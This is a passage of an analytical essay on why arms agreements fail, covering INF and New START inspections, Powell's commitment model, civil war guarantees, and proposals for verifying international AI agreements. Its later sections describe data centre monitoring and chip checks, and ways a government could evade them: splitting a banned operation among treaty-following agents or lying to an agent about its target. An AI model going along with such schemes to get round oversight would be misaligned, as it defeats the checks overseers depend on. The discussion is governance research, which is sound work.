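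Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. For the same thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside the plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans were looking for the SS-20, which the treaty prohibited, but Votkinsk also made a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. Inspectors measured the containers large enough to hold an SS-20 and could open a few of them each year. From 1990 they could also use an X-ray machine to see part of what was inside.

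A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier. Under a limit of 500 missiles, an inspector who found one would have to count the rest to know whether the limit had been broken. Under the INF Treaty, once the deadline for destroying the old stock had passed, a single SS-20 in service anywhere was a violation. But inspectors could visit only the places listed under the treaty. Only satellites and spies could check a forest or factory that the Soviet government had not declared. Each side could also keep its nuclear warheads by removing them before it destroyed the missiles.

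The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres. Russia first denied that any such missile existed, then later acknowledged one called the 9M729 but said its range was under the limit. According to American officials, Russia had tested it over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over a shorter distance from a mobile one, so each test could look legal by itself. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including a missile defence site in Romania whose launchers, it said, could fire cruise missiles.

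A set of questions for judging arms violations from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) includes whether a detected violation was blatant or plausibly ambiguous. The 9M729 was ambiguous enough for the dispute to last five years. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher in Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not establish the missile's range. They also kept much of their own evidence secret to protect its sources, so other countries had to take much of the American case on trust. The United States left the treaty that August, partly over the missile and partly because the treaty did not restrict China's missiles.

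### New START and how much doubt a government accepts

The New START treaty, which came into force in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 in total before the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. They also exchanged detailed data on their forces twice a year.

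The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that an earlier treaty had assigned every type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so counting launchers gave only an upper limit. New START inspectors could count the actual warheads on a missile. They chose a missile at a base, and its crew removed the nose cone to show the warheads under covers that concealed the design. Inspectors could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not nuclear. Proving that an object was a real warhead would have required more intrusive instruments.

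Most of each country's arsenal was outside the treaty. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* gives totals of about 4,300 warheads for Russia and 3,700 for the United States, including stored warheads and shorter-range weapons that inspectors had no right to count.

Washington and Moscow could tolerate this partly because of timing. Verification has to reveal a violation while the other side can still respond, which arms control specialists call timely detection. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the United States would need many months to load extra warheads onto its submarines, and probably several years to put missiles back into 50 empty silos. Inspections about every three weeks, together with satellites, would have had a good chance of catching such a build-up early. Bombers take only days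 or weeks to load, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so loading more onto them would not have broken the limit.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. President Vladimir Putin demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join any future talks. TASS, the Russian state news agency, also cites Russia's complaint that it could not carry out its own inspections in the United States. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, but it stopped exchanging data and did not let inspectors return.

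American intelligence had to rely on satellites and other remote methods. In its report on 2024, the State Department said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* adds that the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. A few extra warheads would hardly matter to a country with more than a thousand, so the department could tolerate the remaining doubt. Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee were less willing to accept such doubt. In 2023, they argued that Russia was untrustworthy and that agreements nobody could enforce made the United States less safe.

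In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. But the two countries made no formal agreement, and Good Authority's *Good to know as New START expires what's next* quotes Trump as saying "if it expires, it expires". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Neither country had any right to inspect the other's arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed forces by loading as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, but considers this very unlikely.

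On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

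## Agreements that fail when nothing is hidden

Some agreements have failed while every important fact was public. New START ended after a public suspension, on a date both governments knew in advance. Soviet germ weapons and Iraq's missing records, by contrast, caused trouble because outsiders could not see the facts. The first premise of the argument from inspection is that past agreements failed because the parties could not check each other's promises. The more common public failures are, the weaker that premise is.

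### A shift in power that everyone can foresee

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell identified a general condition under which the commitment problem Fearon described leads to war.

Suppose A and B both claim a prize, such as a province's taxes, worth 1 this year and 1 next year. Each year they can divide it or fight. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A would have a 90 percent chance of winning this year. B is growing fast, so next year A's chance will be only 20 percent. Both sides know all these numbers.

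If they fight this year, A can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7, and B can expect 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

If A keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. Next year B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will threaten to fight unless it gets at least that much. This leaves A with no more than 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to A, and A attacks now.

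The war wastes 0.2 that the two could have shared. Both would prefer a binding agreement that gives A the whole prize this year and next year gives 0.8 of it to A and 0.2 to B.

| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Peace without commitment, at best for A | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Binding split | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

B would gladly sign the binding split today. But next year it could get 0.7 by fighting and only 0.2 by keeping its word, and A will have missed its chance to fight while it was strong. A expects this, so it does not accept B's promise.

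According to Powell's condition, no believable offer can prevent war if the rising side's prospects in a war improve from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. Here B's prospects improve by 0.6 and peace saves only 0.2. If A's chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, B's prospects would improve by 0.2, and A could do as well from peace as from war. Gradual decline is therefore much easier to negotiate over than sudden decline.

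Powell shows that the same condition applies when a concession itself causes the shift in power, as the Finns feared in 1939. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A state that expected its rival to gain so much power so quickly would be in A's position, even if it knew exactly how the rival's research was going.

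### What an inspection would have to show

Suppose B lets A's inspectors count its soldiers and read its ruler's mind. They find no hidden weapons and a sincere wish to keep the bargain. These findings don't help A much, because B will have no reason to break the bargain until next year, and by then the ruler may have changed his mind or lost office. Inspectors who came back next year could report B's demand for a larger share, but B would be making it openly anyway.

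A needs evidence about how B will decide next year. Suppose B's decisions came from a fixed procedure that left A with 0.8 of the prize however strong B became. If A could read the procedure and be sure that B could not replace it, A would expect 1.8 from peace and have no reason to attack. B would also want to bind itself this way, because it would get 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it expects from war. Program code might make this kind of commitment possible, as a later section explains.

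Reading B's procedure helps A only if it contains the right rule. If the rule is to demand whatever B's strength allows, inspection will confirm A's fears. A deposit held by a third party would work even if A couldn't inspect B's reasoning, provided the deposit was worth more than the 0.5 that B would gain by fighting next year.

Powell makes a similar point about prizes that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. Some scholars treat these as a separate cause of war. He answers that the rivals could avoid the losses of fighting by holding a lottery that gave each side the same chance of winning as a war would. He compares this to two firms choosing arbitration over an expensive lawsuit, which makes sense only if the loser has to accept the ruling. Even if both sides could watch every step of the lottery, they would still have no way to make the loser give up the prize.

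Ordinary verification can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting how far the balance of power shifts. B could agree to limit its army so that A's chance of winning next year stayed above 60 percent. B would still do better than by fighting now. A could accept the limit if inspectors would detect a breach while A was still strong enough to respond, and if A would be willing to do so.

### Two public breaches

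The Huguenots lost the last of their fortified towns in 1629, and with them most of their power to resist the French Crown. According to Musée protestant's *The Edict of Fontainebleau*, the Crown did not begin steadily destroying their rights under the Edict of Nantes until 1661, under Louis XIV. He gradually shut Protestants out of most trades and had their churches pulled down, until only about twenty were still active in October 1685. From 1681, his officials also used violence to make Protestants convert.

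On 18 October 1685, according to van der Linden's *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, Louis signed the edict that ended toleration. It banned Protestant worship, banished pastors and forbade other Protestants to leave the country. The stated reason, in the text printed in Hanover College's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, was that so many Protestants had converted that the old edict no longer served a purpose. The same text declares the new edict "perpetual and irrevocable", the words used for the old edict in the title of an English translation held by the Oxford Text Archive.

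Protestants had watched the demolitions for more than twenty years, so they would have learned little from better information about the king's conduct. Louis XIV was not born until nine years after 1629, so no one that year could have inspected his intentions. The Huguenots needed but lacked a way to restrain future kings after the towns were gone.

Germany's breach of the Versailles arms limits began in secret, with its training schools in the Soviet Union. On 16 March 1935 Hitler's government made it public by announcing conscription. UPI's *Hitler orders military conscription in Germany* (1935) describes Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, reading foreign correspondents the proclamation, in which the government complained that other countries had always rejected the disarmament plans Germany was willing to join. By November, *German Conscription* (1935), an editorial in New Zealand's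 Ashburton Guardian, put the army at 400,000 men, four times the Versailles limit, and its target at half a million.

Some facts were still secret. Three days after the announcement, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that he wished he could find out how much Germany was spending on arms. His speech, in Churchill Archives Centre's *Churchill warns of German rearmament*, used indirect evidence, such as the 13,000 people who had moved in a year to Dessau, where Junkers built aircraft. The Ashburton Guardian reported widespread doubt that Germany wanted only equality with its neighbours. But the breach was public, and the governments that could have enforced the treaty did not. In June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35 percent the size of the British fleet, well beyond the Versailles limits.

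Powell uses Britain's uncertainty about Hitler's aims in the 1930s to show that learning the truth can make war more likely. In standard models where private information is the only cause of war, a country that knew what its rival wanted would always prefer to concede it, because a settlement avoids the losses of war. Britain instead became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior British official, Alexander Cadogan, thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but advised against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France went on making concessions. A few days before the war began in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

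Powell considers the reply that Hitler was the one who lacked information. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler might have expected it to give way over Poland too. Powell accepts that this could explain the events of 1939 but finds Germany's air offensive against Britain in the summer of 1940 much harder to explain this way.

The case also does not fit the worked example very well. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that in the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state has every reason to keep the peace while it grows stronger. But they count Germany and Japan among the weak but rising states that went to war. The 1930s are therefore better evidence that full information does not always bring peace than that a foreseen shift in power caused this war.

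### Civil wars and outside guarantees

Famous cases cannot show how often agreements fail for lack of commitment. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines which disputes become wars. Civil wars provide more cases. Powell cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Fearon observed that after the first few years, the two sides usually know each other's strength and determination well, so private information poorly explains why they keep fighting.

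*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that the two sides in a civil war keep fighting because peace would leave them defenceless. Countries that make peace can keep their armies behind their own borders, but the sides in a civil war normally have to disband their forces or merge them. Whoever complies first can no longer enforce the terms or survive an attack. The agreement itself thus causes the kind of sudden shift in power that Powell describes. Even if both sides sincerely want peace, each knows how much the other could gain by cheating.

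Walter examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years, and looked at whether an outside power had promised to protect the two sides while they carried it out.

| | Lasting settlement | Victory for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Peace talks but no guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No peace talks | 0 | 24 |

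Every guaranteed settlement succeeded, while only 2 of the 35 wars without a guarantee ended in a successful settlement. Those two exceptions, in Colombia and Yemen, support her explanation because neither side had an organised army of its own to disband.

During the negotiations in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather control the army and give the white leader Ian Smith every seat in parliament than have a majority while Smith controlled the army. Mugabe's side signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of whom would stay with the rebels at their assembly points. In Uganda in 1985, the government and rebels agreed on how to share power and form a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force. The parties never carried out the agreement.

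Outside powers may have offered guarantees where peace was already likely. Walter tried to allow for this by looking only at the 17 wars that reached peace talks. All six guaranteed settlements held, while only two of the other 11 wars ended in a settlement that held. If guarantees made no difference and outsiders had chosen six of the 17 wars at random, the chance of picking six that would succeed is about 1 in 440. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but outsiders do not choose at random and may have recognised which talks were promising.

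Some of her classifications also strengthen the result. Three African states promised a force for Chad in 1979, but it did not arrive on time and the settlement collapsed. She still classifies Chad as a war without a guarantee, so the failed promise does not count against guarantees. She counts the Lebanese settlement of 1976 as a success, although historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's 1972 peace passed the five-year test but broke down in 1983.

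Later researchers questioned whether guarantees need to involve force. In *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, Peceny and Stanley (2001) argue that outsiders can end civil wars without coercion by promoting liberal democracy, which changes the combatants' institutions and how they see themselves. Nicaragua is one of Walter's six successes, but its guarantee was 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers.

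Walter had also concluded that unarmed observers do little good. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) tested this against what happened after civil wars ended. War resumed in 39 percent of cases with peacekeepers and 42 percent without, but peacekeepers tended to go where neither side had clearly won, which made peace harder to keep. After adjusting for such differences, Fortna estimated that observer missions after the Cold War reduced the risk of renewed war by about 81 percent, lightly armed forces by about 86 percent, and missions with authority to impose peace by just under half. The estimate for observers is very uncertain because it rests on only seven missions.

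An observer cannot stop an attack, so the success of these missions may mean that information matters more than Walter's theory suggests. Observers can reassure each side that the other is disarming. They can also make a breach embarrassing or expensive, for example by reporting it to governments that provide aid. This would help enforce the agreement as well as provide information, and Fortna's estimates do not separate the two effects.

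*Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements* (Mattes and Savun 2010) gives more direct evidence for the value of information. It examines 51 settlements made between 1945 and 2005. War was less likely to resume when an agreement provided for international monitoring, required the parties to give military information to outsiders, and let someone verify that information. The paper's explanation is that each side can remain uncertain about the other's strength after the fighting stops. Walter also gave verification a larger role in her later book, *Committing to Peace*, which treats outside "enforcement or verification" as critical after a treaty. The first premise of the argument from inspection is therefore partly right about civil wars, though these studies do not show what share of failures better information would have prevented.

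Walter's comparison also leaves out a common way civil wars end. IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that many wars fade out without a formal settlement while armed groups remain in place. Nearly half of these informal endings do not lead to renewed civil war. Since both sides keep their weapons, neither goes through the defenceless period that Walter thinks prevents agreement.

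Some peace terms seem to work better than others even without foreign troops. *Private goods for peace* (2025) finds that agreements lasted longer if they gave regions financial powers or helped former fighters return to civilian work, while most promises of economic development made no difference. This may be because a region that collects its own taxes has money to use if the central government breaks its word, whereas a promise to build roads depends on the government's continued goodwill.

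## What inspection reveals besides compliance

In 1932 the British Admiralty advised the cabinet against letting foreign inspectors check whether Britain was keeping to an arms limit, because it feared they would also discover that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The shortages were acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about them. A government that intends to keep an agreement may refuse inspection to hide this kind of weakness. The Admiralty would have rejected the fifth premise of the argument from inspection, that opening up does no greater harm than the mistrust it removes.

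Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use the Admiralty's warning as evidence for a general theory. They argue that states seldom agree to stop arming, even though it is expensive, because the access inspectors need to expose cheating often exposes weaknesses too. Fear of secret cheating does not by itself explain the lack of agreements, since states can let each other's inspectors in to detect it.

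### Enough access to catch a cheat, but not too much

In their model, state A wants state B not to build a new weapon. In each round, A either attacks or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. Attacking stands for any costly response, including an arms race. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. A deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating that B is better off complying. The security requirement is that inspectors learn so little of military value that A would rather keep the deal than exploit what it knows.

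A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these can conflict. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch B during a round of secret arming. Arming lowers B's payoff by 0.4 and has a one in five chance of producing the weapon, which would leave B 8 better off than if A had caught it. B gets a reward worth 2 for keeping the deal, but loses the reward if inspectors catch B or the weapon appears. Cheating is worth 0.2 × 8 − 0.4 + 0.8 × (1 − *t*) × 2, or 2.8 − 1.6*t*. Keeping the deal is worth 2, so B complies if *t* is at least 0.5.

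A gets 10 from the deal. Attacking would be worth 8 if A knew nothing about B's defences, but inspection with a level of access *t* raises this to 8 + 5*t*, so A keeps the deal only if *t* is at most 0.4. Checking compliance requires a *t* of at least 0.5, so no level of access works, although both sides would gain from an agreement. If inspectors could check compliance equally well while revealing half as much about B's defences, attacking would be worth 8 + 2.5*t*, and any *t* between 0.5 and 0.8 would work.

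Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection had no effect on how a war would go, A and B could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, A would notice B's arming at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by trying one. The proof concerns weapons that B chooses to build, so it does not help when B is simply growing faster than A, as in Powell's model, because inspectors would find no breach to report.

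A and B cannot agree to the deal because nothing holds A to its promise not to use what its inspectors learn about B's defences, even if A makes that promise sincerely.

### Evidence from three arms races

The great powers' agreements between the world wars fit the theory well. The naval treaties signed at Washington and London limited large warships without inspectors. Such ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and conscripts could quickly enlarge an army. France insisted on inspection, and Britain refused. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French, as well as possible enemies, how little that promise was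 worth.

Coe and Vaynman rely on Gregory Koblentz's research for their account of Iraq. During the 1990s the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA placed its own people on the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspectors wanted to search the palaces where Saddam lived, and to question the office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. In recorded meetings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

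Koblentz found no evidence for the rival theory that Saddam kept others unsure about his weapons to deter Iran. His account explains the quarrels over palaces well. But Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. Iraq's missing records and early lies would still have left doubts, and the invasion came even after Iraq's leaders had ordered full cooperation.

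The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks it asked for continuous access to only one factory. It also designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but not dangerous.

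By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Officials who disliked an agreement for other reasons could also have used spying as an excuse. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight. Some of these may cover weapons that satellites and spies can watch, as the theory predicts, while others may be promises that nobody cared enough to check. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a change of leader or social unrest can create the uncertainty that makes rivals willing to agree.

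### Secrets in a data centre

The trade-off is worst when permitted and forbidden work go on in the same building. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of controlling it, and Daley applies their reasoning to AI. Data centres fall between missile silos, which look like nothing else, and germ laboratories, which can pass for vaccine plants. They are big and use a lot of power, but their chips can serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

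Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain amount of computation. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips the other side has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how fast that country could mobilise its computers in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work.

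Better software lets a monitor reach the same confidence with less data, but Daley argues that it also extracts more secrets from whatever data the monitor receives. Even a series of bare confirmations that each run was within the limit could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images, electricity use and hiring records. The inspected state must also expect its rival to store the data and analyse it again later with better systems. So it hands over less data, and its rival, left with more doubt, asks for more access.

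Whether better software narrows the room for agreement depends on which effect is larger. In the worked example, better software would help if it let inspectors reach *t* = 0.5 with so little data that A gained less than 2 in an attack. Daley offers no measurements and claims only that a stronger monitor *can* make agreement harder. He wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else in a way the inspected side can audit, a property he calls filterability and considers unproven against a hostile state. His agreement also suits only rivals who both want warning of each other's progress. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

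### Which checks are ready

Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). A cheat would have to defeat all of them. Together they should establish that owners declared their work accurately and that nobody was doing undeclared work on known chips or in hidden data centres. The table also includes site inspections and some checks on exported chips. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin site inspections immediately (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip checks would take about a year to introduce (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

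| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips stay in declared data centres | Usable now, if the host lets them in |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Usable now, but depends on how loyal the staff are to the cheat |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Usable now, but good liars may pass |
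| National intelligence | Hidden sites and undeclared work | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Checks on exported chips | Where chips are, who uses them and for what | About a year |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic matches the declared work | Needs research and new devices |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running part of the work | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and secure facilities |
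| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what each chip did | Basic versions exist, but a hostile state could probably defeat them |

The checks that are ready to use tend to be the ones that reveal the most. An inspector walking through a data centre sees more than the number of chips, and an employee who reports a violation also knows how the employer trains its models. Most devices that could check compliance without exposing these secrets need more research. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. That is true if the only aim is to detect cheating, but Britain refused this kind of access in the 1930s.

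Some of the missing devices are in early design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes network taps that would commit a data centre's owner to a fixed record of all the centre's traffic, without needing a processor that both sides trust, but nobody has yet built the demonstration device. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

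Hidden data centres are a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis, which found that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That finding doesn't show how small a facility would have to be to escape notice. The paper also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

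In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), researchers from China and Western countries discuss verification methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They conclude that these methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and consider how the US and China could develop verification tools that both would trust.

Official talks have concentrated on steps that expose much less. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Each would decide what to report, so neither would have to admit inspectors. Rival companies have been cautious too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, write that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year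 to stress-test each other's models, but only those already available to the public.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government could need less monitoring if its AI systems refused to break its agreements. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that follow their government's instructions unless an instruction would violate a designated treaty. An agent managing a country's cyber operations, for example, would refuse an order to attack a power grid that the treaty protected. A rival would need good evidence about what the agent refuses to do, but it would not have to read the agent's orders or watch its daily work, which would expose far more than compliance.

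Tests can provide some of that evidence, but a rival would also want to know how the agent behaves in untested situations. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate international agreements after a few years of research. They expect this to be extremely difficult with much more capable systems, where it becomes part of the general problem of making an AI reliably do what people intend. Physical measurements do not help predict how an AI will behave. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts AI models with two Soviet missiles that shared a first stage but that inspectors could tell apart with instruments.

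The rival must also confirm that the agent it tested is the one at work, which requires trusting the chips that report what software they are running. Even then, a government with a thousand treaty-following agents could give the forbidden jobs to a single ordinary agent or to its human staff. The agents would be a commitment in the strict sense only for tasks the government could not do without them, so the rival would still have to search for hidden chips.

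An agent could also sincerely follow its own reading of a treaty and still end up in a dispute over what the treaty means, as the princes did over the Peace of Augsburg. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could apply the usual international rules of interpretation, or that a treaty could set special rules and create its own court. An agent also has to know the facts. A government might divide a prohibited operation among several agents so that each part looked lawful, or lie to an agent about what it was attacking. To rule this out, the rival would need to see some of the orders after all.

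### Showing only pass or fail

Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether the inspected state is complying. The UN inspectors in Iraq had roughly that job, and the CIA infiltrated them. A machine has no loyalties, which is one attraction of the sensor designed for the INF Treaty. For warheads, engineers have developed information barriers, in which a computer takes a detailed radiation measurement but shows inspectors only a green or red light. The owner may still fear that the computer is storing the measurement, and the inspectors may fear that the owner has rigged the light.

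Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, found a way to avoid recording the secret at all. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The paper illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups holding the same number of marbles, somewhere between 1 and 100, and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus that number. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. If the cups held different numbers, Alice could pass only by putting different numbers in the buckets and correctly guessing how Bob would pair them with the cups.

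The warhead test replaces the marbles with neutrons, particles that pass through some materials more easily than others. It uses detectors filled with droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. The test works as follows, with invented numbers for a single detector position:

1. The inspectors obtain a reference warhead that they believe is real, for example by choosing one at random from missiles on duty.
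2. The owner knows that about 300 neutrons will register behind a real warhead at this position. In private, it prepares two detectors with about 700 bubbles already in each, to bring the total to 1,000.
3. The inspectors choose at random which detector to put behind the reference warhead and which behind the object they are testing.
4. A machine sends neutrons through both objects under the same conditions.
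5. The inspectors count the bubbles. If both objects are real, each detector should show about 1,000.

The actual test uses many positions, and a genuine warhead gives the same total at all of them, so the inspectors see a blank image. The random variation in the totals also reveals nothing, provided the owner prepares the detectors correctly. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. If the owner put in exactly 700 bubbles every time, the totals would vary by about 17, the square root of 300, and inspectors who repeated the test could work out the secret number. The owner therefore draws the starting number from a Poisson distribution with an average of 700. Two independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count, so the total varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, however the bubbles divide between the starting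 number and the neutron count.

Suppose the owner substitutes a fake that lets 400 neutrons register. The detector shows about 1,100, roughly three standard deviations too many, and other positions are likely to show errors too. The owner could hide this by preparing one detector with 600 bubbles, but if the inspectors put that detector behind the reference warhead, it will show only 900. The owner has an even chance of getting away with this once, and less than one chance in a thousand of getting away with it ten times in a row.

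Philippe and colleagues (2016) later tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes and could detect differences. The method shows only that two objects are alike, so it needs a real warhead as the reference, and it can't reveal warheads hidden elsewhere. The owner also has to position everything carefully, because a badly aligned real warhead would produce an uneven image that reveals some of the secret.

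Similar methods exist for computation. Lawfare describes techniques by which one government could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result was correct, without revealing the data. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights.

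These proofs need a precise statement to prove. A program can check that a training run used less than a given amount of computation, but nobody can yet express "this model is safe" in a form a program can check. Some checks also require judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that assesses whether an employee is fit for work. Ideally, a checker could confirm the conclusion without seeing the medical records, and with far less work than the original assessment. The paper cites earlier results showing a limit on how much work a checker can save when a computation consults an outside source of answers, even if privacy isn't required. A secure proof also still reveals its answer, so a long series of passes could expose the timing of a laboratory's work, as Daley fears.

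### Telling secrets only to a party that cannot use them

Some negotiations fail because one side needs to reveal a secret, such as the strength of its army. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Suppose country 1 would gain two points from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose three from an attack on the other place. Guessing would lose it half a point on average, so country 1 does not attack.

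Inspectors who assessed country 2's army would also find its weak point, and country 1 would then attack it. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse inspection even though it would like to prove its strength. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers less than a strong country 2 will accept, and they fight. Being able to reveal everything truthfully does not prevent this war, because revealing everything would leave country 2 worse off.

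DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each party submits a commitment device, a fixed rule for what it will disclose to each other party and how it will act, both of which can depend on the contents of the other parties' devices. Country 2's device could be designed to reveal everything to country 1 only if country 1's device commits country 1 to leaving the weak point alone and offering terms that match country 2's real strength.

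Their theorem identifies the outcomes that such devices can support in equilibrium, where no party expects to gain by submitting a different device. These are exactly the outcomes that meet two conditions. The outcome must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan, possibly using a shared random signal, would produce it. It must also be interim individually rational, meaning that each party, knowing its own secrets but not the others', expects to do at least as well as it could if the others jointly punished it. The outcomes that meet both conditions can include efficient ones, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

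To prove the theorem, DiGiovanni and Clifton give every party a device that recognises the others. If all the devices are the expected ones, they disclose their owners' secrets and carry out the plan. If one party submits a different device, the other devices disclose nothing to that party, share their secrets among themselves and choose the actions that hold it to the lowest payoff they can enforce. The second condition ensures that a party cannot expect to gain by deviating in this way. The arrangement therefore depends on the threat of punishment, and a later section discusses what else such threats could do.

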